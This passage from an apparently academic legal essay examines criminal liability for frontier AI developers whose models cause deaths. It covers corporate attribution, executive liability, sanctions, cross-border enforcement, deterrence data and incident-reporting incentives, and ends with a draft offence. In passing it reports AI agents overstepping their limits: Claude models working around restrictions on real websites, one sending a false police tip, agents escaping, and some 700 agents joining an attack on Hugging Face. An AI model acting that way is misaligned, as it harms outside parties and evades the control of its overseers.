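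Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced this rule on 29 June 2026. A company now commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, and a good compliance programme is no defence. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. The test depends on a manager's real influence, not their title, so it could well cover a developer's head of safety. Parliament introduced the same test for economic crimes in 2023, but prosecutors had not used it by July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026).

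If the head of safety had read the log and let the release go ahead, the company would be guilty under section 250. The section covers managers lower in the company than the old rule did, but it still requires one senior manager to have committed the whole offence, so prosecutors can't combine what different people knew.

Under the American federal doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a company is liable for a crime by any employee, however junior, who was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if the employee was disobeying orders. But as the law professor Mihailis Diamantis explains in *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), if no single employee did anything wrong, there is nothing to attribute to the company. In 1987, a federal appeals court tried to fill this gap in a case about a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. It held that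 if different employees each know part of what the bank must report, the bank knows all of it. Few other courts have adopted this "collective knowledge" doctrine.

Under Britain's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, a company's liability depends on how it organised the activity, and no individual need be found guilty. Senior management's part in the breach must be substantial, but their own failings need not be gross, and prosecutors can combine the failings of several people. The jury must consider whether the company broke health and safety legislation, how serious the failure was and how much risk of death it posed. It may also consider whether attitudes or accepted practices in the company encouraged the failure. The CPS adds that near misses, cost-cutting and a failure to follow the company's own written procedures may be relevant. A developer's neglect of its own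 safety framework would therefore be good evidence.

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 also poses difficulties in AI cases. The developer must have owed the patient who died a duty of care under the civil law of negligence, and a judge might doubt that it owed one to a stranger in a hospital that never bought its product. The CPS also warns that a one-off failure may not be enough for the offence.

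The table shows how the four rules would apply if the head of safety or the chief executive had known about the missing test, and if nobody senior had. The first three rows assume an offence that requires a knowing breach.

| Rule | The chief executive knew | Only the head of safety knew | Only the engineer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing mind | Guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |
| Senior manager | Guilty | Guilty if the head of safety let the release go ahead | Not guilty |
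| American federal rule | Guilty | Guilty if the head of safety let the release go ahead, partly to benefit the company | Guilty only if the court combines the employees' knowledge |
| 2007 Act | Guilty if the breach was gross | Guilty if the breach was gross | Guilty if senior management had organised releases badly enough |

The 2007 Act deals best with a decision that passed through many teams, but its requirement of a gross breach loses the main advantage of constructive manslaughter. A drafter could keep the Act's focus on organisation and drop the word "gross". The company would count as knowing that a test was missing if anyone responsible for the test or the release knew. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the way senior management organised releases was a substantial reason why the release went ahead despite that knowledge. A company would be guilty if nobody there reads the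 log, but not if an engineer forged the log to get round a sound procedure.

English law may already allow a company to commit constructive manslaughter through a senior manager, because section 250 attributes a senior manager's offences to the company, and section 20 of the 2007 Act, which abolished gross negligence manslaughter for companies, does not cover constructive manslaughter. Freshfields' *All Crimes, All Companies* (2026) argues that prosecutors can now use section 250 for gross negligence manslaughter too, but this is doubtful because section 250 does not repeal section 20. Constructive manslaughter poses little risk to AI developers while *Lowe* excludes failures to act.

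### Counting the AI system's conduct as the company's

Diamantis would extend the American rule from employees to software, so that an algorithm's conduct counts as a company's own if the company has substantial control over the algorithm and claims substantial benefits from it. In 2015 a robot at a Michigan car-parts factory entered an area where it should not have been and crushed the head of a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he could not simply argue that one of them had killed her. He had to look for an earlier negligent act that led to her death. Under Diamantis's proposal, a court could say that the factory's operator killed Holbrook if the operator could have modified the robot or shut it down.

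Establishing who acted does not settle who was at fault. In a 2019 post on Oxford Law Blogs, Diamantis suggested that the law should attribute the same mental state to a company using algorithms as it would if employees had behaved the same way. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) develops the comparison by treating some algorithms as employees for liability purposes.

The proposal to treat an agent's acts as the developer's adds little where the underlying breach is a release without a required safeguard, since the release is already the company's own act. It would matter more where no AI safety duty applies. For example, breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime when a person does it. If an agent's intrusion counted as the developer's act, prosecutors could build a manslaughter charge on it in the traditional way, and the rule against basing the charge on an omission would not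 apply. They might also be able to prove a guilty mind. Slabe describes an investigation that found around 700 agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. If 700 employees had done the same thing, a court would hardly believe that their company did not know what it was doing.

Slabe objects that *respondeat superior* ignores the company's precautions, so a careful developer would be as guilty as a careless one. Diamantis agrees that the doctrine measures fault badly, so he would use it only to attribute acts to the company. He would infer fault from a pattern of conduct, but a single fatal intrusion may not establish one. The control test also creates a bad incentive, because a developer might escape liability by publishing its model's weights, after which it can no longer monitor the model or shut it down. Diamantis later set out criteria for any such scheme and found, in *Vicarious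 Liability for AI* (2023), that most available liability models fail them. His proposal would help people like Holbrook's husband to sue, but it is a weak basis for a homicide conviction.

### Reaching the executives

A fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders, and the executive who approved the release may have left by the time the company pays. The American responsible-officer doctrine is the most direct way to hold such executives criminally liable. Joseph Dotterweich ran a drug wholesaler in Buffalo that shipped mislabelled and substandard drugs. A jury convicted him but could not agree about the company, and in 1943 the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. The prosecution did not have to prove that he knew about the shipments, only that he had a responsible share in them.

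The court explained the doctrine further in the 1975 case of Park, the president of a supermarket company with rats in its warehouse. Park had 36,000 employees and had left sanitation to subordinates, who assured him that they were dealing with the problem. But inspectors had already found similar conditions at another of the company's warehouses, which gave him reason to doubt that this system was working. He was guilty because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not do so. An AI executive who relies on a summary that lists a team's checks as complete would be in much the same position if that team had missed a test before.

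An officer who claims he was powerless to prevent the breach must produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then prove that he could have prevented it. A head of safety whom the chief executive overruled could use this defence, but the chief executive rarely could.

The doctrine does not require knowledge, so it suits only the basic offence of releasing a model without a safeguard, and only if the penalty for an individual is a fine or a temporary ban from managing releases. Courts have allowed harsher penalties in food cases, and in 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month jail terms for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak. An executive should be guilty of causing a death only if he knew that the safeguard or test was missing, could have stopped the release and let it go ahead.

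In Britain, a director is guilty of a company's offence under the Health and Safety at Work Act if he consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect (section 37). But an individual cannot commit corporate manslaughter, even as an accessory, so prosecutors who want to charge an executive with manslaughter have to use gross negligence manslaughter. The CPS considers that charge most suitable in small companies, where one person may be responsible for most of what went wrong. An executive at a large AI developer is therefore much less exposed to it than the owner of a small building firm.

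A legislature could instead make each developer name a safety officer before it releases anything. British banks already have to tell their regulators what each senior manager is responsible for, and the Automated Vehicles Act provides for a nominated individual. But the company would choose the officer, and could pick someone to take the blame for others. The criminologist John Braithwaite heard of companies with a "vice-president responsible for going to jail" when he interviewed drug industry executives in the 1980s.

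### Keeping the blame off the wrong person

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) warn in *Operational Agency* that blame may also fall on whoever was nearest to the accident, regardless of how much control that person had over the AI. The backup driver in Uber's fatal self-driving crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But Diamantis points out that people who monitor self-driving cars predictably lose attention, which the company could have planned for. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be the engineer on duty when an agent escaped.

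The statute should therefore hold a named officer liable only if he had the power to stop the release and the power to spend the money and assign the staff needed to comply. If he lacked either power, liability should pass to whoever held it, usually the chief executive. South Korea's law is less careful because it also covers someone with corresponding responsibility for safety, so a chief executive can try to shift liability to the safety chief.

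Ordinary engineers should be liable only for what they personally falsify or conceal. Victoria's industrial manslaughter offence exempts ordinary employees. An engineer who makes an honest mistake in a test may deserve to lose his job, but the company should have had someone check the work.

Someone who warned in writing before a release that a specific test was missing should not be liable for that omission, provided they told a person with the power to stop the release. This protection should not cover anyone who had that power themselves, because an executive could then object by email and still approve the release. A general complaint that the company is moving too fast should not count either, because staff would send one before every release to protect themselves.

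A written objection also proves that its recipient knew of the concern. Some companies might therefore discourage staff from writing anything down, so the law should require a log of objections that managers cannot edit and auditors can read. In the example, the log would protect the engineer, and senior management would have to explain why nobody read it.

### Sanctions other than fines

After a conviction under the 2007 Act, a court can make a remedial order requiring the company to correct the breach and any weakness in its policies that the breach revealed. The prosecution must ask for the order and must first consult the relevant safety regulator. The consultation requirement is sensible for AI, since few judges could design a testing programme. The order must set a deadline, but a company that ignores the order faces only another fine.

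American courts can put a company on probation and supervise it for years. After a gas pipeline explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, in 2010, a federal court convicted the utility PG&E of safety violations and sentenced it to five years' probation with an outside monitor. During that period, one of its power lines started the 2018 Camp Fire, and PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. A compliance order for an AI developer should therefore cover how the company approves every release, not just the safeguard that failed.

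A court could also restrict the model. Slabe suggests ordering a company to withdraw a model or withhold a capability. A milder order might let customers keep using a chatbot but stop it from running as an agent until the company has added the missing safeguard and an auditor has tested it. Banking offers a precedent for restricting a company's business. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 over its failure to control money laundering, a regulator also capped the size of its American retail business.

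Such an order cannot undo the release of weights that thousands of people have downloaded, and withdrawing a model overnight could endanger patients if hospitals depend on it. Since a conviction may come years after the release, the order, like the offence, should cover later models with the same flaw, and a regulator should be able to impose temporary restrictions before the trial.

A publicity order under the 2007 Act requires the company to announce its conviction, the details of the offence and the fine. The press would report a frontier developer's conviction anyway, so the order would be more useful if it made the company tell every business customer what had gone wrong and which models were affected, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker.

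### Developers based abroad

The 2007 Act applies to companies incorporated anywhere, as long as the victim suffered the fatal harm in the United Kingdom. It could therefore cover a Californian developer whose agent killed a patient in Leeds, but not a London developer whose agent killed one in Lyon. Section 250 also covers foreign companies, but if all the conduct took place abroad, a company can be guilty only if it would have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. An AI statute should avoid this hypothetical test by copying the 2007 Act's rule about where the harm occurs.

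Enforcing a conviction abroad is harder. Countries generally do not collect each other's criminal fines without a special agreement. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so an American executive could resist extradition for an offence that no American state has created. A local subsidiary is easier to reach, but English courts normally consider only the convicted company's own resources when setting a fine. Prosecutors should therefore charge the company that trained and released the model, even if the group has only a small sales office in the country.

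A government has more leverage when it can restrict a developer's access to its market. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to extend parts of the Online Safety Act, including its enforcement powers, to AI services run from abroad, though only to deal with illegal content and certain crimes. The Online Safety Act lets a court order payment companies and internet providers to stop serving a website that breaks the rules. A similar power would matter to a foreign developer with many British customers, but it would have little effect on one that publishes its weights for free and sells nothing in Britain. To control the use of that developer's models, the law would have to forbid local businesses to run them without the required safeguards.

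## What prosecutions do to accident rates and incident reporting

Supporters of a homicide offence for AI developers hope it would save lives mainly by prompting more care from companies that never stand trial. Nobody can test this for AI yet, but several countries have for years convicted companies and managers over deaths at work, and they also record how many such deaths occur.

### South Korea since 2022

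South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with 50 or more workers and in January 2024 for those with five to 49. Workplaces with fewer than five remain exempt. 민주노총's *중대재해처벌법 50인(억)미만 사업장 적용유예 연장 반대 의견서* (2023), a trade-union paper opposing a further delay for workplaces with fewer than 50 workers, counts 9,380 accidental deaths at work between 2013 and 2022, 76 per cent of them at these smaller workplaces, which the Act did not cover for its first two years.

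The official compensation figures behind that total show 828 accidental deaths in 2021, 874 in 2022, 812 in 2023 and 827 in 2024. Each death is counted in the year the state approves compensation, so some of the 2022 deaths happened before the Act. The rate per 10,000 workers fell from 0.71 in 2013 to 0.43 in 2021 and 0.39 in 2024, so it was falling faster before the Act than after it.

The delay for small workplaces allows a better test. If the Act was saving lives, deaths should have fallen faster where it already applied. A second official series counts the fatal accidents that the labour ministry investigates by size of workplace (or by contract value for building sites).

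| Year | Deaths at larger workplaces | Deaths at smaller workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 256 (covered) | 388 (not covered) |
| 2023 | 244 (covered) | 354 (not covered) |
| 2024 | 250 (covered) | 339 (covered, except the smallest) |

In 2023, when the Act did not yet cover smaller workplaces, deaths fell by 9 per cent there and by 5 per cent at larger ones, the opposite of what the Act's supporters would expect. In 2024, when the Act was extended to smaller workplaces, deaths there fell by 4 per cent while those at larger ones rose slightly. This fits the supporters' expectations better, but the numbers are too small to rely on. A single fire that year, at the battery maker Aricell, killed 23 people, a toll larger than three of the four yearly changes in the table.

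Deaths then fell sharply in 2026. NewsTomato's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026) gives the totals for January to September as 510 in 2022, 459 in 2023, 443 in 2024, 457 in 2025 and 366 in 2026. If deaths were independent events, chance alone would change a total of this size by 20 or slightly more from one year to the next, so a fall of 91 is probably real. The Act had been in force throughout, but President Lee Jae-myung had since declared "war" on industrial accidents, and the ministry had stepped up inspections of dangerous workplaces from September 2025. *산재 사망 20% 줄었는데 제조업은 '역주행'…50인 이상 사업장 사망 31% 급증* (김, 2026) reports that the ministry attributes part of the fall to those inspections. Fewer falls from height account for 82 per cent of the improvement, and on-site inspections can prevent such accidents. Deaths at larger factories rose by 31 per cent over the same period, mostly because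 of a few big fires and explosions.

Perhaps the president's campaign also made executives more afraid of the Act. Nobody can separate that from the inspections with these figures.

Most executives convicted under the Act stay out of prison, but some have received prison terms. In December 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the first prison sentence under the Act, one year for the head of a steel company after a subcontractor's worker died (The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Confirms Prison Sentence for Korea Steel CEO*). A two-year sentence followed in 2025 over a worker's fatal fall (The Asia Business Daily's *Former Samkang S&C CEO Receives Finalized Two-Year Prison Sentence*). The National Assembly's research service found in August 2025 that courts had suspended about 86 per cent of the prison sentences they imposed under the Act, and that roughly three-quarters of all cases since 2022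 were still under investigation. It did not find a clear improvement in safety. The justice minister blames the suspended sentences on a lack of sentencing guidelines, as 비즈한국's *Will the Supreme Court Establish Sentencing Guidelines* reports.

Prosecutors have also struggled to convict the owners of large groups. The first accident under the Act, a quarry collapse, killed three people two days after the law took effect. In February 2026 a court acquitted the chairman of the Sampyo group over the collapse, although he had sometimes attended briefings and given instructions (The Asia Business Daily's *Court*). A lawyer who handles such cases told the newspaper that it is hard to punish owners, as the law intends, without a concrete link between their decisions and the accident.

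The Act might still have changed how companies work without yet changing the number of deaths. 민주노동연구원 (2025), a union confederation's research institute, asked safety staff from both labour and management whether companies were building and using safety systems. This is a sensible measure because deaths are rare at any one company. But safety staff owe some of their influence to the Act, which may bias their answers, and those answers can't show whether a new procedure saved anyone.

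### The Aricell case

The Aricell fire of June 2024 led to the Act's best-known prosecution. In September 2025 a district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, a senior executive, to 15 years each. An appeals court cut the sentences to four years for the father and seven for the son. The Supreme Court upheld those sentences on 20 October 2026, along with a fine of 800 million won for the company, or about $26,000 for each person who died. Jung (2026), in *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners*, explains that the appeals court reduced the sentences after overturning some charges and giving credit for settlements with the bereaved families.

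One of those charges failed because the appeals court held that the safety rules required an emergency exit for each building, not each floor, and that no rule clearly defined an emergency passageway. Searchers had found 21 of the 23 victims in a second-floor work area, with partitions and a temporary wall between them and the exit. The company also had no criteria for judging how well its safety managers did their jobs, but that allegation failed because the prosecution had not proved that the lack of criteria led to the deaths, according to 최 (2026), in *대법원, '아리셀 참사' 박순관 대표 징역 4년 확정*. A drafter should expect both problems with AI, where the duties are vaguer and many of them concern management.

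The Supreme Court was stricter about paperwork that exists only for show. Aricell had rules for assessing risks, but they did not specifically address the danger that lithium batteries might explode, and the court held that such rules do not satisfy the Act. By the same reasoning, a developer would be in breach if its safety framework, however long, did not specifically cover what its own models can do.

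Aricell also had warnings. Prosecutors said that batteries exploded three times between November 2021 and March 2022, and that the company never took them into account in its safety planning. Two days before the fire, another battery exploded. The company should have stopped work on the other batteries made at the same time and stored them separately, but it piled them up in the room where people later died.

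### Britain, Australia and the United States

Britain's corporate manslaughter offence has produced far fewer prosecutions than the 10 to 13 a year that officials predicted. By the early 2020s, prosecutors had won only around 30 convictions since the offence took effect in April 2008, nearly all against small or medium-sized companies. In 2011, Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings became the first company convicted and was fined £385,000, after a trench collapse killed a young geologist. Later guidelines raised fines, and in 2022 a court fined the recycling company Alutrade £2 million.

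Deaths at work in Britain fell from about 230 in the year before the offence took effect to about 150 two years later, and to 124 in the year to March 2025. The timing alone is not enough to credit the new law, because the early fall came before prosecutors had won a case and during a recession that left many building sites idle.

Australian convictions are rarer still. Queensland's offence dates from 2017. In the first case, in 2020, a court fined Brisbane Auto Recycling A$3 million after an unlicensed driver killed a worker while reversing a forklift, and gave its two directors suspended sentences for a related offence. In 2022 a judge sentenced a business owner, Jeffrey Owen, to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months, after a generator fell from a forklift and killed his friend. The first company convicted in Victoria, a stonemason's, was initially fined A$1.3 million in 2024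 for another forklift death. The national death rate halved from about 3 per 100,000 workers in 2007 to 1.5 in 2017, before Queensland's offence could have had much effect. It then fell only slightly, to 1.3 in 2024.

In the United States, wilfully breaking a safety standard and causing a worker's death is a federal crime, but it is prosecuted so rarely that the law deters hardly anyone. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has counted fewer than 150 federal criminal cases over workers' deaths since 1970, a period in which roughly 400,000 people died at work. Most of those deaths involved no wilful breach, but it is hard to believe that only one in several thousand did.

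So these records mostly show how seldom prosecutors use such offences. They don't show that the offences fail to deter. A law might work precisely by frightening companies into compliance, in which case it would produce few trials. Changes in industry, medicine and the willingness to report injuries also affect the totals. (Deaths are at least harder to hide than injuries, which is why they are the better figures to compare.)

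Researchers have had more success measuring milder enforcement. California's safety agency used to inspect randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries, which is close to an experiment. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. They reported in 2012 that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces. Johnson later studied the federal safety agency's press releases about penalties. The agency generally issued them only for penalties above a certain amount, so he could compare workplaces near companies whose penalties fell just above and just below the cut-off. One press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry about as much as 210 inspections.

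These results favour an offence that inspectors can use before anyone dies, because its penalties would be more frequent and more certain. They also suggest that some of the deterrence usually attributed to punishment comes from publicity. There are so few frontier developers that each would hear about a competitor's conviction.

But accident figures could never confirm that a law had made AI disasters less likely. If a fatal AI disaster happened once every ten years on average, a law that achieved nothing would still have about a 14 per cent chance of being followed by 20 years without one. Regulators would have to judge the law by the smaller failures that come first, and they learn about most of those only when somebody reports them.

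### Why pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. The crew told United, which warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by inviting pilots and air traffic controllers to report such incidents. Many were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports. NASA now receives about 100,000 a year and removes names before passing on what it learns. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who made it, and it waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets some other conditions.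 Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

Denmark provides unusually clear evidence that protecting staff from punishment increases incident reporting. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for aviation staff but promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most honest mistakes. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year of the new system. The promise probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since staff could now be punished for not reporting. But without it, many might well have stayed silent despite the legal duty.

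But there is also some evidence that prosecutions discourage incident reporting. In December 1998, controllers at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport cleared a Delta Air Lines jet to take off while a tractor was towing another aircraft across the runway. The Delta crew saw it and stopped in time, and nobody was hurt, but Dutch prosecutors still charged three controllers. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has written that controllers' incident reports fell by about half afterwards. This evidence covers one organisation over a short period, and nobody knows how many of the missing reports would have mattered. Still, controllers who could face trial over a near miss have an obvious reason not to report one.

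Many people in aviation oppose criminal trials after crashes. In 2006 the Flight Safety Foundation and other aviation bodies issued a joint resolution against prosecuting people for accidents, except in cases such as sabotage or particularly reckless conduct. They argued that investigators need witnesses to speak freely, and that trials focus on blaming someone even when an accident had many causes. Prosecutors and bereaved families reply that a company should not escape trial just because its negligence involved an aircraft. Trials can also be unreliable. A French court convicted Continental Airlines in 2010 over the 2000 Concorde crash because a metal strip had fallen from one of its planes onto the runway, but an appeal court overturned the conviction two years later.

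The Flight 447 case weakens the argument that prosecution deters everyone from reporting safety problems. France has long prosecuted airlines after crashes, but Air France crews still reported the sensor problems that the company then neglected. If anything, the risk of being convicted for ignoring reports should encourage companies to pay attention to them.

A 2014 European regulation requires aviation staff to report certain incidents within 72 hours. To protect those who report, governments generally may not punish an accidental violation they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Applied to AI, that standard would protect an engineer who misread a test result, but not a developer that knowingly released a model without a required safeguard.

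### Ramakrishnan's objection and what developers now volunteer

Unlike pilots, AI developers can often choose whether to discover a danger. A pilot who lands on the wrong runway knows it, but a developer may have to pay people to find out whether its model can break into hospital computers.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that even the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason not to investigate new risks or disclose them. This especially worries him because society depends so heavily on developers to discover and understand those risks. He therefore calls relying only on liability after the event "in certain respects perverse". After an accident, the victim's lawyers can use the record of a test that revealed the danger to show that the company knew about it, whereas if the company never ran the test, they have to argue about what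 it should have known.

Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers, and in 2024 he and his co-authors argued that the threat of lawsuits encourages precautions (van der Merwe and colleagues). He concludes that governments urgently need to regulate models before release, with officials or neutral experts who can make sure that developers investigate properly. He also proposes that when a model does something that would be a serious wrong or a crime if a human did it, the victim should be able to put the case to a jury without further evidence of what the company did wrong. Companies would then gain less from ignorance, because victims would depend less on company documents. The rule would be too harsh for a homicide trial, though, where the prosecution has to prove fault.

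The threat of prison ought to make the problem worse, but a company can gain only so much by not looking into what its model can do. It needs to know this to sell the model, and courts can punish plain indifference. The information most at risk of being lost is probably about incidents that hurt nobody and that no outsider would notice.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published some information of this kind in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

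In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

State law probably did not require Anthropic to disclose any of this, since nobody was hurt and the events do not obviously meet the narrow definitions of a critical safety incident. A stricter deadline might not have helped much with the false tip either, because a deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does not make the company discover it sooner. To speed up discovery, the law would need to require developers to monitor what their agents do on outside systems and check the records promptly.

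The disclosure could also be used against Anthropic. If a later Claude model worked around a restriction, entered a hospital's network and caused a death, prosecutors would want to show the jury Anthropic's own account of how earlier models behaved, as proof that the danger was foreseeable. They would have less evidence against a competitor that had seen the same behaviour and kept quiet. Without some protection, a manslaughter law would therefore penalise companies for being candid.

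### Four ways to keep the reports coming

Suppose a company discovers that it has breached a safety duty that carries a $20 million penalty. If it says nothing, the authorities have a 10 per cent chance of finding out. Its expected loss is $2 million if it hides the breach and $20 million if it reports it.

Suppose prosecutors can prove the breach in only a quarter of cases if they cannot use the report as evidence. Suppose also that disclosure halves the penalty, concealment adds $150 million to it, and whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 30 per cent.

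| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $20 million | $2 million |
| Prosecutors cannot use the report | $5 million | $2 million |
| Half the penalty after a report | $10 million | $2 million |
| Extra $150 million for concealment | $20 million | $17 million |
| Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery | $20 million | $6 million |
| Half the penalty and the extra for concealment | $10 million | $17 million |
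| All four | $2.5 million | $51 million |

With these figures, none of the four remedies alone is enough to make a selfish company report, but a discount combined with a penalty for concealment is. Different figures would change the result. The table also omits a third choice, never to look for breaches. A company that does not know about its breach cannot conceal it, and its staff cannot reveal it, so it still expects to lose only $2 million, slightly less than the cost of reporting under all four remedies together. This is a small-scale example of Ramakrishnan's problem, and the answer is a separate penalty for failing to monitor or test.

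Barring prosecutors from using a report against whoever made it is the remedy closest to aviation's. British workplace law already has a similar rule. A safety inspector can require people to answer questions, but prosecutors can't use the answers against the person who gave them. For AI, the bar should cover only the report itself, and only if it was truthful and on time. Prosecutors should still be able to seize the model's logs and test results, even if the report told them where to look. Wider protection could cause convictions to be overturned, as happened in the United States. Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, immunity for his testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury later convicted him of three crimes, but an appeals court set the convictions aside in 1990 because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial.

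A bar of this kind should also have limits. If a developer reports that its agents are escaping but leaves them running, the report should not protect it if they cause a death the following week.

Sentence reductions are easier to design because courts already use them. The US federal sentencing guidelines give a convicted company a culpability score. The score normally starts at 5, which sets the fine at one to two times a base amount. A company that promptly reports its own offence, cooperates fully and accepts responsibility loses 5 points. At a score of zero, the fine is between 0.05 and 0.2 times the base amount, a cut of at least 90 per cent. A large company whose senior people took part in the offence is more likely to score 10 before the reduction, and losing 5 points then only halves its fine. These rules do not cover every kind of offence, but an AI statute could copy the method.

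Lower penalties for self-reporting seem to work best when companies also expect inspections. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to come forward if the agency had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Enforcement may therefore encourage reporting, provided that the company gains something by reporting first.

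A heavier penalty for concealment is most important where the penalty for the original offence is severe. In Florida, a drunk driver who killed someone and stayed at the scene faced a mandatory minimum of four years in prison, while one who fled, sobered up and surrendered later might get less. The state responded in 2014 by introducing the same four-year minimum for leaving the scene of a fatal crash. An AI manslaughter offence would create the same temptation unless hiding the danger carried at least as heavy a penalty as admitting it. But the heavier penalty should apply only to knowing concealment. If it also covered honest delays, companies would send regulators many trivial reports to be safe, and the serious ones would be harder to find.

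Whistleblowers help mainly by making it riskier to hide a breach. California already forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers. In an industry with few employers, protection from dismissal may not persuade someone to risk a career, but a reward might. In 2021 the American road-safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had revealed that Hyundai and Kia were slow to recall cars with faulty engines. The companies had agreed to penalties of $210 million. Rewards can tempt people to wait until reporting a problem would earn them more, so an AI law should pay less to someone who delayed a report while the danger grew.

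Companies sometimes object that a duty to report forces them to incriminate themselves. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination protects only individuals. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v United States* (1988) that an employee must hand over his company's records even if doing so would incriminate him, although prosecutors may not tell the jury that he produced them. A state can therefore require a developer to report its own breach and punish it for refusing. English law extends the privilege to companies, so a British statute would have to override it expressly.

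The engineer who discovered the breach keeps the privilege against self-incrimination for what he personally knows, so the duty to report should fall on the company, which can choose someone else to sign. If the law made him file the report himself, he could refuse to answer whenever his own mistake was involved, and the regulator would lose the account of the person who best understood what had gone wrong.

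## A draft offence applied to three cases

A drafter who accepted the arguments so far about duties, fault, causation and penalties could write the offence in seven clauses. A real statute would need many more definitions, but this version is complete enough to test on particular cases.

1. A frontier developer commits the basic offence if it breaches a listed duty, knowingly or through gross negligence, and the breach adds a real danger to someone's life.
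2. The listed control duties are to apply the safeguards and complete the tests that regulations require before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company; to run any test that switches those safeguards off inside containment of a specified standard; and to protect model weights to a specified standard. The listed information duties are to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of an imminent risk of death, and not to hide a continuing danger by lying about it or suppressing a required report.
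3. If the company breached a control duty, the court presumes that the breach was dangerous, but the company may prove that it was not.
4. The company commits the higher offence if the breach causes a death and a reasonable developer would have foreseen a risk of death or serious injury. For a control duty, the prosecution must prove that the death would not have happened without the breach. For an information duty, it is enough that the undisclosed danger led to the death through one of the company's own models, unless the company proves that the breach no longer affected the risk or that no recipient could lawfully have acted on the information. A user's deliberate act is no excuse if the duty exists to prevent acts of that kind.
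5. The company has a defence if it took all reasonable care to prevent the breach. For the basic offence, the company must prove this. For the higher offence, it need only produce some evidence, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence.
6. A manager who could have prevented the breach and did not may receive a fine or a ban from managing releases. Only a manager who knew of the breach and let it go ahead can go to prison, and only for the higher offence. Ordinary engineers are liable only for what they falsify or conceal.
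7. Prosecutors may not use a truthful and timely report as evidence against the company that made it, and the court must reduce the fine of a company that reported its own breach. Neither protection covers harm that the company could have prevented after it reported.

Clause 1 includes gross negligence to cover a company that never checks whether its tests have run. A drafter who wanted the offence to cover only deliberate wrongs would leave gross negligence out. A grossly negligent company cannot use the defence in clause 5, because it cannot have taken all reasonable care. The defence can help a company with sound procedures when one employee knew of the breach and hid it from the company, for example by forging the test log.

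Clause 7 gives companies more protection than they have now. *SB 53* exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, but prosecutors can still obtain them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers whether reporters should be anonymous. Anonymity works for pilots, but frontier developers are so few that readers could often guess which one filed a report. The draft protects companies only from prosecutors, so victims could still sue. LawAI, a think tank, calls safe harbours that limit ordinary tort liability a "risky bet" while so much about AI risk remains uncertain.

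Others would draft the offence differently. Schulhofer's argument about luck would remove the higher offence, and Ashworth would convict a company of causing a death only if it was at fault for the death itself. Anyone who objects to putting a burden of proof on the accused would delete clause 3, so that prosecutors had to prove the danger, as they must in Italy. Slabe would replace the list of duties with a test of whether the company's precautions were reasonable. The September proposal by Florida's Attorney General does not depend on a breach either, and it would make companies compensate victims as well as pay fines, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Slabe's test and the Florida proposal would both cover harms that no regulator had foreseen, but they would make the law less certain.

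### The Hugging Face intrusion

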